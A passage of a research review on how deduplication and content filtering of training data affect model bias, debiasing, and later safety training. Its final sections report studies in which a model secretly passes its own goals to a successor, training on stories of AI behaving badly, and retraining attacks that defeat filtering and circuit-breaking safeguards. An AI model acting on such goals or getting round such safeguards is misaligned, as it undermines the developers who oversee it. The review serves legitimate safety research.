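Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend. They point to increased bias at 410 million and 12 billion parameters and reduced bias at 70 million and 6.9 billion. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had the largest average decline. Some individual changes are tiny. One set has only 107 pairs, so a change of 1.87 points there is two pairs.

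Deduplication strengthened the largest model's pronoun preferences in opposite directions on two tests, which suggests that it didn't simply remove text about one gender. On the shortest ChatGPT sentences, the 12-billion-parameter model already favored "she", and deduplication widened the difference between female-leaning and male-leaning pairs from 21 to 49 points. On sentences from WinoBias, one of the older tests, the model already favored "he", and the difference widened from 55 to 72 points.

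Chance could explain much of this variation. Each comparison uses one original and one deduplicated model, and random choices such as the starting weights and data order can also affect bias scores. Judging how large a difference is meaningful requires evidence like that in *PolyPythias* (2025), which retrained Pythia models with different random seeds and tracked their gender bias. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, left open whether fluctuations in another gender-bias score came from the models or the test. Belem and colleagues also chose sentences without strongly gendered words, so their results provide little evidence about stereotypes of nurses or engineers.

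### Languages and dialects

Deduplication might affect speakers of different languages unequally. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained separate models on data from before and after deduplication in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Deduplication generally improved benchmark scores, but the size of the improvement varied widely and had no visible relationship to how much data a language had, so developers can't assume that deduplication harms only languages with little data.

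Penedo and colleagues note that their benchmarks don't measure bias or diversity. They also trained a separate model for each language, so their results don't show what happens when languages share a model. If a developer mixes languages in proportion to the text left after deduplication, languages with more duplicates will make up less of the mixture than before.

Repetition may have some value when a language has very little text. *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages* (2026) describes copying a whole collection of Nahuatl text several times before training word embeddings on it. The agreement score on a word similarity test rose from 0.459 to 0.495 with one method and from 0.357 to 0.483 with another, but a third method got worse. Copying everything is much like training for more passes over the data, so the result doesn't mean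 that developers should keep the duplicates they find on the web. These methods are also far simpler than a language model.

No published study appears to have measured how deduplication changes a dialect's share of a text dataset. The closest evidence is about filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 pretraining datasets. An automatic classifier found it in at most 0.18% of documents. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language.

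Deas and colleagues also note that many websites publish hip-hop lyrics, which end up in these datasets. If several sites post the same lyrics, deduplication would lower the dialect's share of the data without removing much of its variety. It could even make everyday speech a larger part of the dialect text that remains. Counting documents alone would not show whether variety was lost, so a useful audit would also record how many distinct texts and sources a group loses.

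Text deduplication can also treat pages about different people as duplicates. When Abbas and colleagues applied SemDeDup to C4, it removed pages that shared a template and differed only in a few words, such as a name or a place, even at strict thresholds. Such pages contain little new language, but the deleted ones may be the only pages in the dataset about a particular town or person.

*CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the usual fixed cut-off with a weighted vote on texts whose similarity is between 0.90 and 1, to keep more of the rare technical documents. Developers could adapt the idea to protect rare dialects or places, though they would first need to know which ones their deduplication removes.

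The FACET count is good evidence that deduplication can shift the balance between groups, but neither the image results nor the Pythia results show that the shift always goes in the same direction. A standard correction, such as always giving pictures of women more weight afterwards, could therefore make the imbalance worse in some datasets. Developers can avoid this by counting groups in their own data before and after deduplication, then correcting only the shift they find.

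## Do filters delete the counterexamples that debiasing needs?

Counting how many examples each group has can miss the loss of examples that debiasing needs. A filter might leave the share of texts about women unchanged but remove most of the texts about women who repair engines. Such texts are counterexamples, training examples that go against a misleading pattern in the data, and many debiasing methods work by making a model learn more from them. In small image and text classifiers, filters that keep only easy or typical examples usually remove counterexamples faster than other data. Filters that target the misleading pattern can do the opposite and reduce bias.

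### How debiasing uses counterexamples

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for data in which nobody has labeled the misleading feature. One of the test datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, an ordinary network recognized 50.3% of digits in a test where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the pattern. The same pattern did no harm when the task was to name the color.

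The researchers concluded that a network relies on a misleading feature only if that feature is easier to learn than the right one, in which case the network learns it early. In their experiments, the loss on images where the misleading feature matched the label quickly fell toward zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose before it fell.

Learning from Failure uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The biased network has a modified loss, (1 − pᵠ) / q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times pᵠ, so the network learns mostly from examples it already finds easy. The debiased network has the ordinary loss, but each example gets a weight:

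weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + debiased network's loss)

Suppose the biased network gives a counterexample's true label a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0, and the debiased network gives it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The counterexample's weight is then 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.69) = 0.81. For an image that follows the pattern, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.7, which gives a weight of about 0.03, so the counterexample counts about 30 times as much.

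The table shows accuracy on tests without the misleading pattern. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually appears with its own image distortion.

| Counterexamples in the training data | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, debiased | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
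| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

Debiasing helped in every row, but it never made up for the scarcity of counterexamples. On Colored MNIST, when counterexamples fell from 5% to 0.5%, the debiased network lost 22 points and the ordinary one lost 42, so debiasing helped more as counterexamples became rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the benefit peaked at 19 points and fell to 14 when only 0.5% of the images were counterexamples. A filter that removes counterexamples can therefore make a debiased model perform worse even where the debiasing method works as well as before.

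Newer methods also depend on counterexamples. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat an example as a counterexample if its embedding lies closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. Within each class, they average the counterexamples and the remaining examples separately, then use the midpoint of the two averages to estimate what the class would look like without the misleading pattern. If a class has 1,000 examples and 20 are counterexamples, those 20 determine half of the estimate. The method skips any class in which it finds no counterexamples.

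### Why dropping hard examples makes a model more biased

Developers have good reason to drop examples that are difficult for a model, since many are mislabeled or garbled. But counterexamples to a misleading pattern are also difficult for a model that has learned the pattern. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) uses this kind of filtering to make a model biased on purpose. After each pass over the data, it multiplies the weight of the examples the model got wrong by a number between 0 and 1, if the model has already learned most of their class. Setting the number to 0 deletes those examples. The aim is a network that has learned the misleading pattern and little else, so that a second network can learn from its mistakes. A developer who cleaned a dataset this way would train their only model on the remaining examples.

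Cutting a dataset does little to remove the misleading pattern itself. When Hu and colleagues trained on a tenth of a celebrity-face dataset, accuracy on test faces that followed the pattern fell only from 98.4% to 94.0%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) examines the scores that researchers commonly use to choose a small training set from a large one. One of these, EL2N, is meant to measure how difficult an example is by the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true label. With two classes, it is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the true label, so an example scores 0.07 if p is 0.95 and 1.13 if p is 0.2. But in a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, removing the background changed the score considerably. A common-looking bird could score as more difficult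 than an unusual one only because of its background.

They also proved a version of this result for an idealized network with two classes. Let α be the share of examples that follow the misleading pattern. Early in training, the misleading feature dominates if

strength of the misleading feature × (2α − 1) > strength of the right feature

The expected loss is then below ln 2, the loss from guessing between two classes, on every example that follows the pattern, and above ln 2 on every counterexample. A score based on loss therefore separates the examples that follow the pattern from the counterexamples. For this to happen, the misleading feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the right one if 95% of examples follow the pattern, but five times as strong if 60% do.

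To test the effect, Fazla and Hashemi kept 10% of each of four image datasets and trained a classifier on each selection. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. The last column is a benchmark that requires knowing every image's group.

| Dataset | Easiest 10% by EL2N | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | Random 10% with groups balanced |
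|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 53.5% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars | 35.6% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.0% |

Keeping the easiest images was worse than choosing at random on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, it lowered the worst group's accuracy by 22 points but average accuracy by only 3, so a developer who checked only the average would see little wrong. Keeping the hardest images isn't a dependable remedy, because it helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two.

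Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found much the same on ten datasets, two of them text. They kept 40% of each and held the number of training steps constant, so shorter training can't explain the results. On nine of the ten, keeping the easiest examples by EL2N led to lower accuracy on the worst group than keeping a random selection. On a dataset of online comments that mention different identities, that group's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 43.2%. The exception was recognizing hair color in celebrity photographs, where it rose from 58.9% to 79.0%.

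They also measured the selected data directly, by dividing how common a feature is within a class by how common it is overall. With two classes of equal size, this ratio is at most 2, which it reaches when the feature never appears with the other class. They used a version of UrbanCars in which certain objects tend to appear beside certain kinds of car. The ratio was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 1.54 in the hardest tenth and 2.0 in the easiest. So among pictures with the object most closely tied to one kind of car, about 4% were counterexamples showing the other kind in the random tenth, compared with 23% in the hardest and essentially none in the easiest.

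Dharmasiri and colleagues concluded that scores based on embeddings carry less risk of worsening bias. One such score measures how far an image lies from the center of its cluster, and on the same cars it left the ratio at 1.92 or 1.93 whichever images the researchers kept. But in their experiments, keeping the most typical images by this score lowered the worst group's accuracy on eight of the ten datasets, and Fazla and Hashemi found a drop on all four of their datasets.

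The difficulty of the remaining counterexamples also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the same number of examples from each group and varied only how difficult those examples were. Choosing the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy no higher than choosing at random, and often lower. A developer who only counts the remaining counterexamples could therefore overestimate how useful they are.

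These are all classifiers trained on labeled data, but ordinary pretraining text has no class labels. The closest equivalent would be a filter that drops text another language model predicts badly, and neither paper tested one.

### How much weight the survivors need

Suppose a dataset has 950 texts that fit a stereotype and 50 that contradict it. To give both sides equal influence, a developer would weight each counterexample by 950 / 50 = 19. If a filter first removes 10% of the texts that fit the stereotype and 60% of those that contradict it, 855 and 20 remain, and the required weight rises to 855 / 20 = 42.75.

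| | Texts that fit | Counterexamples | Weight needed per counterexample | Each counterexample's share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950 | 50 | 19 | 1% |
| After filtering | 855 | 20 | about 43 | 2.5% |

The weight grows by the ratio of the two survival rates, 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. A filter that removed the same total of 125 texts at random would leave about 831 and 44, and the weight would stay at 19.

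A weight of 43 can balance the totals, but the model still trains on only 20 different texts. Each text now counts as 43 copies in every pass, which raises the risk of memorization. A few odd texts among the 20 would also strongly affect what the model learned about the whole group.

The developer could avoid large weights by deleting texts that fit the stereotype until the two sides match in number. That would leave 100 texts before filtering but only 40 afterwards. Neither weighting nor deleting works if no counterexamples are left, which can easily happen with rare combinations. If only three texts contradict a stereotype and the filter removes each independently with a probability of 60%, the chance of losing all three is about 22%.

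A developer can make these counts without training a model. The difficult part is deciding which stereotypes to count.

### Whom real filters remove

Several audits have compared datasets before and after filtering. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter used to build several widely used image datasets. The filter embeds each image and its caption with CLIP and drops pairs whose similarity is too low, on the assumption that the caption describes the image badly. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection of web images, and kept the most similar 30%.

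Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity terms. This resembles what earlier researchers found with a keyword blocklist for the text dataset C4, although CLIP wasn't trained to detect offensive material.

The filter also widened the gender gap. Among about 11,000 sampled images with a single face, a commercial face-analysis program labeled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. With labels based on CLIP's embeddings, the share fell from 44% to 42%. DALL·E 2's filters also shifted the balance toward men.

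Those figures are totals for each group, and the evidence closest to counterexamples comes from pairs of words. Hong and colleagues took captions that mentioned a man or a woman along with another common word, and compared how often the two kinds passed the filter. "Technology" and "career" were among the words that passed much more often alongside words for men, while "queen" and "girl" passed more often alongside words for women. A filter with this tendency is more likely to remove a picture of a woman working with technology than the equivalent picture of a man, so a later debiasing step would have fewer pictures of women working with technology.

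In the audit, filtering did not consistently remove minorities more often than the majority. By the CLIP-based labels, images of Black people passed most often and images of Asian people least often. Images of White people, the majority, had the second-lowest pass rate. Among people under 20, images of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men. Captions and images can also show opposite patterns. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, even though images of women passed less often than images of men. Hong and colleagues caution that their labels are software guesses and that some differences may reflect how different websites write captions.

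For text, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Deas and colleagues similarly found that most filters favor mainstream White English over African American Language. All of these studies measured only the data, so they can't show how much a model's behavior would change.

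### What detoxified models lose

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored every document in C4 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They filtered the documents at three thresholds, the strictest of which kept only 22%, and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on each filtered set. Given 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, the model trained without this filtering produced at least one continuation the classifier judged toxic for 44% of prompts, compared with 17% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

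Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text the researchers tested, but by different amounts. Without filtering, the losses on sentences about female and male actors were almost equal, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among the sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the difference.

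The filtered models had less varied data, and Welbl and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a random 22% of C4. The smaller dataset probably accounts for some of the general increase in loss. The differences between groups are harder to explain that way, particularly the difference between men and women, for whom loss was about equal before filtering.

The classifier's errors are a likely cause. Among the outputs from the most heavily filtered model that the classifier still rated more likely toxic than not, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

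*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traces such errors to the training data of toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so the names of minority groups become associated with abuse. Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining, either by fine-tuning it on nontoxic comments or by steering its output, so their results aren't about pretraining filters. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

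A toxicity filter could make a model worse at predicting text about a group while weakening the model's stereotypes about that group. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts that mention a minority, of which 300 are abusive, and a filter removes 90% of the abusive texts and 30% of the harmless ones. That leaves 30 abusive texts and 490 harmless ones. The model trains on about half as much text about the group, but the harmless texts, which are the counterexamples to the link between the group and abuse, now make up 94% of it instead of 70%. Neither Welbl and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured whether this happened in their models.

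### Filters that reduce bias

A filter can also remove the examples that create a misleading pattern. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) applies such a filter to language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the second sentences to fit a given label and left clues in them. If "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, for instance, a model can guess the label without reading the first sentence.

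Their method, z-filtering, looks for features that are too closely tied to a label:

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, and p̂ is the share of them that have a given label. With three labels, an uninformative feature should have a p̂ of about one third. If a word appears in 300 examples and 150 are contradictions, z is about 6.1, far more than chance would produce. Before adding each batch to the new dataset, the program finds the features with the highest z for each label in the data collected so far, then rejects new examples that combine one of those features with that label. The filter would therefore reject a contradiction containing "nobody", which fits the pattern, and keep an implication containing it, which is a counterexample.

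Wu and colleagues also combined their dataset with a debiasing method called product of experts, which trains a small model on the misleading clues alone and then focuses the main model's training on what the small model can't predict. This tested a filter followed by a method that relies on counterexamples. They reported scores for all four models, using BERT, a small language model, on SNLI, a standard inference dataset. The hard test contains only questions that a model can't answer from the second sentence alone.

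| | Ordinary training, hard test | Product of experts, hard test | Ordinary training, full test | Product of experts, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Filtered and generated data | 82.8% | 84.5% | 88.1% | 87.7% |

On the hard test, the interaction is 84.5 − 82.8 − 82.9 + 80.3 = −0.9 points. Together, the two steps gain slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because they correct some of the same bias. But the debiasing method still adds 1.7 points after filtering, so the filter evidently didn't remove the counterexamples that debiasing needs. The 0.9-point difference is small enough to be chance, since each product-of-experts result comes from a single run.

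The score on the full test, where the misleading clues are useful, fell by nearly 3 points. The result also can't be credited to filtering alone, because Wu and colleagues added examples written by a fine-tuned GPT-2 and ended up with a larger dataset than the original. Z-filtering would have discarded about 85% of the examples from their first generator, so they retrained it to produce fewer biased ones. The method also requires someone to list the suspicious features in advance.

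Fazla and Hashemi's own method avoids that last requirement. Much like Learning from Failure, it trains a biased network and a second network that learns what the first one misses, but it uses them to choose data. It keeps the examples that are hard for the biased network and fills any remaining places with examples whose right feature is easy to learn. Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on UrbanCars, compared with 81.2% and 66.0% for training on all the data. Discarding 90% of a dataset can therefore make a classifier much less or much more biased, depending on which examples are removed.

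### Does balancing work on filtered pretraining data?

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is the nearest test in pretraining. The researchers trained more than 150 models that match images with captions, to find out how much balancing the data reduces gender bias. They distinguish representation bias, in which a model favors one gender overall, from association bias, in which it links a gender to an occupation. Their algorithm keeps each image–caption pair with a probability chosen so that men and women become equally common and gender is unrelated to occupation. It removes about 10% of the data. Because it deletes pairs instead of giving some a large weight, it only slightly increases the model's exposure to the pairs it keeps.

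Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in models trained on lightly filtered data. The models classified images better but did worse at finding the right caption for a picture. The researchers traced this to the deleted pairs, which showed people more often than the pairs that were kept. People also appear more often in tests of caption matching than in tests of image classification.

Goals within the balancing step could also conflict. When the algorithm also had to separate gender from related objects, such as computers and briefcases, representation bias fell further, but association bias got worse than with simple balancing. This is probably because the data couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once. A shortage of counterexamples would make that even harder. If every picture of a pilot showed a man, for example, the algorithm could break the link between pilots and men only by deleting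 all the pictures of pilots.

The researchers then added a quality filter that dropped pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, the general kind of filter that Hong and colleagues audited. They trained two models of a newer design, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples of the filtered data, one with balancing and one without. To measure association bias, they showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. The figures below are the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

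| Test photographs | Filtered data | Filtered and balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Balancing reduced the gaps by 12–28%, so enough counterexamples had survived the filter for balancing to have an effect. Quality no longer suffered, as accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5% and the share of pictures whose correct caption ranked in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

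Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that better data and a better design removed balancing's negative effect on performance. That is plausible, but they changed the filter, the design and the amount of training at the same time. They also trained no SigLIP models on unfiltered data, so the experiment can't show whether balancing would have reduced bias more without the filter.

No published study appears to have compared pretraining with and without a filter, and with and without debiasing in each case. Welbl and colleagues filtered but didn't debias. OpenAI filtered and reweighted the data for DALL·E 2 but published no bias scores for the models. Two more SigLIP models, trained on unfiltered data with and without balancing, would complete the comparison for image–caption models. For language models, almost all of the comparison remains to be done.

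## Does filtering harmful text help or hinder later safety training?

Filters for harmful text can delete examples that later safety training needs, much as they can delete the counterexamples that debiasing needs. Many developers use both filtering and safety training. For its Beam model, Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and merged that copy with a more general one. In experiments on language models, the effect of filtering depended on the type of harm. Removing toxic text made toxic behavior harder to correct later, while removing dangerous scientific facts gave protection that later safeguards alone did not.

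### What toxicity filters take away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one set of experiments, they deduplicated C4 and then removed documents that Perspective API scored above a chosen level of toxicity. Models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing it. The researchers tested recognition after fine-tuning each model on labeled examples of offensive and hateful text, so the fine-tuning didn't make up for what the filter had removed.

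The strictest filter kept 61% of C4 and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Having less data doesn't fully explain the drop, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised performance by 1.7%, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7%. The model trained without the least toxic documents was also the best at recognizing toxicity.

Filtering for quality had a different effect, improving the models' recognition of toxicity by about 2% but also leading them to produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier, built by Google for its PaLM model, that favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. The mildest setting removed 9% of C4 and raised question-answering performance by 2.5%.

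Part of the reason may be that toxic text can be well written. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores, and books combine careful prose with strong language and erotic scenes. When the researchers removed books, which made up about 7% of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity fell by 1.3%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also made the model more toxic.

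These results suggest that a quality filter could offset some of the benefit of a toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues didn't test the two filters together, because each of their models differed from the baseline in only one respect. They also used Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output, so the measured drop in toxicity may partly reflect that classifier's errors.

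### Why some toxic text made a model easier to correct

Poor recognition of toxicity could weaken later safety training, since methods that suppress a behavior often rely on the model's internal representation of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Olmo-1B, a language model of about 1 billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, in amounts from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

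The main correction the researchers tried was steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it writes, without changing its weights. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless text using the head's activations. They chose the 30 heads with the best probes and shifted those heads' activations away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model generated text. A larger shift meant stronger steering.

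They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen. The last column applies the interaction formula from the start of this reference, counting the absence of 4chan data as filtering. A positive number means filtering and the later step together reduced toxicity by less than expected from their separate effects.

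| Later step | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | +11 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | +10 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | +20 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | +28 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | +25 |

Without steering, leaving out 4chan lowered toxicity by 8 points. Weak steering lowered it by 33 points in the model trained with 4chan. The steered model trained only on C4 scored 36, though it would have scored about 8 if these effects had added up. Its score was more than twice that of the steered model trained with 4chan. A developer who chose the training data by comparing only the base models would therefore have ended up with the more toxic final model.

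Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the comparison should consider loss as well as toxicity. With medium steering, the model trained with 4chan had a loss of 2.85 on web text and a ToxiGen score of 8.2. The C4-only model needed strong steering to get down to 19.8, at a similar loss of 2.88. On a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, the model trained with 4chan scored 14.3 and the C4-only model 13.3 at these settings, so 4chan gave no advantage there. It still helped with lighter steering, where the model trained with 4chan scored 20.1 at a loss of 2.65 and the C4-only model scored 20.4 at 2.72.

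Li and colleagues think the toxic posts gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A language model has to represent more features, such as topics and tones, than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

Each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction. If the value is 0, shifting activations along one feature's direction does not change the other features. If it is close to 1, the shift changes another feature almost as much as the intended one. For instance, a model that had read little toxic text might represent toxicity and informality in nearly the same direction, so steering it away from toxicity would also make it more formal.

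In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added more examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8. The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained only on C4. But the 4chan model had more attention heads with highly accurate probes, which is useful because steering needs only a few such heads.

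Recognition of toxicity kept improving as the share of 4chan rose, but steering worked best at 10%, so a clearer representation can't explain everything. Above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model. With fine-tuning and DPO, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15%. Perhaps the model's growing tendency to write toxic text eventually outweighed the benefit of representing it clearly. The best share could be quite different for a larger model, since these models trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens.

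The experiment also provides weak evidence that including 4chan data in training helps a model resist attack. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan data and 46% of the time against the model trained only on C4. With 200 prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better when the target was scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about areas of biology that someone could misuse. The strongest filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which was 8–9% of documents. Other versions used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtered models did much worse on questions chosen as a harmless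 stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no apparent loss of general ability.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt how the model processes a harmful topic. Circuit-breaking trains small sets of extra weights so that text on that topic produces activations at right angles to those it produced before, while activations for harmless text stay the same.

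Each safeguard covered a weakness of the other. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. They also resisted deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could still use an answer contained in a passage supplied with the question, as might happen when a model can search the web. Circuit-breaking made them much worse at this.

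Models with both filtering and circuit-breaking resisted the widest range of attacks, although none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. Filtering evidently didn't remove anything that circuit-breaking needed. One likely reason is that the filtered models could still understand text about biology, so they still had internal processing for circuit-breaking to disrupt.

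O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote biology papers to contain false information and trained models on them, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better at guessing answers from superficial cues. If so, the added data weakened the filter's measured effect without necessarily restoring dangerous knowledge.

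### Adding examples of good behavior

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect in a model similar to the one in which false biology documents failed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They wrote 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, a model designing its successor must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly passing on its own.

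The researchers made a filtered dataset by using keywords to remove most text about AI, around 9% of pretraining documents, and replacing it with other documents from the same collection. For other models, they generated millions of articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a situation like one in the questions and behaves well or badly. These made up about 1% of the training data. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO.

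The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the 2,671 questions that had matching documents. The last column gives results for prompts that also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
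| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |

Before post-training, adding good examples to unfiltered data reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while filtering alone reduced them only to 31%. On 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6% and filtering cut it to 22%. Still, the documents dealt with much the same dilemmas as the test. Stories about kind and loyal AI characters in everyday settings worked much less well, so the result may depend on writing examples for the behavior a developer wants to change.

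Before post-training, filtering alone cut misaligned answers from 44.7% to 30.9%, a drop of 13.8 points. When the data also had good examples, filtering cut them from 9.2% to 4.2%, a drop of 5 points, so the interaction is 8.8 points. Filtering therefore helped less alongside good examples when measured in points, but more when measured proportionally, cutting misaligned answers by 54% instead of 31%.

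After post-training, most of the benefit of the good examples remained, but the extra benefit of filtering almost disappeared. Among models with good examples, the filtered one was 2.4 points worse without the added instruction and 2.0 points better with it. These small differences could be noise, especially since Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Without the good examples, filtering still reduced misaligned answers by 4 to 6 points in these two tests.

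Post-training slightly weakened the effect of the good examples, and without the added instruction it raised the filtered model's misalignment from 4% to 16%. The researchers think this happened because the post-training data focused on refusing harmful requests from users, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. Safety data for one kind of harm may undo some progress on another.

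Bad examples made the base model more misaligned, but after post-training it gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model, 27% compared with 35%. This resembles the result with 4chan, and the researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct. But when bad examples appeared only in the last 9% or 1% of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 45%. The cause is uncertain, because the model trained on bad examples throughout had already become less misaligned during the last stage of pretraining, before post-training began.

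Tice and colleagues tested good examples with filtered and unfiltered data at all three timings. They give no misalignment rates for bad examples with filtered data, so it is unclear whether a few synthetic bad examples could replace the ordinary discussion of AI that the filter removed.

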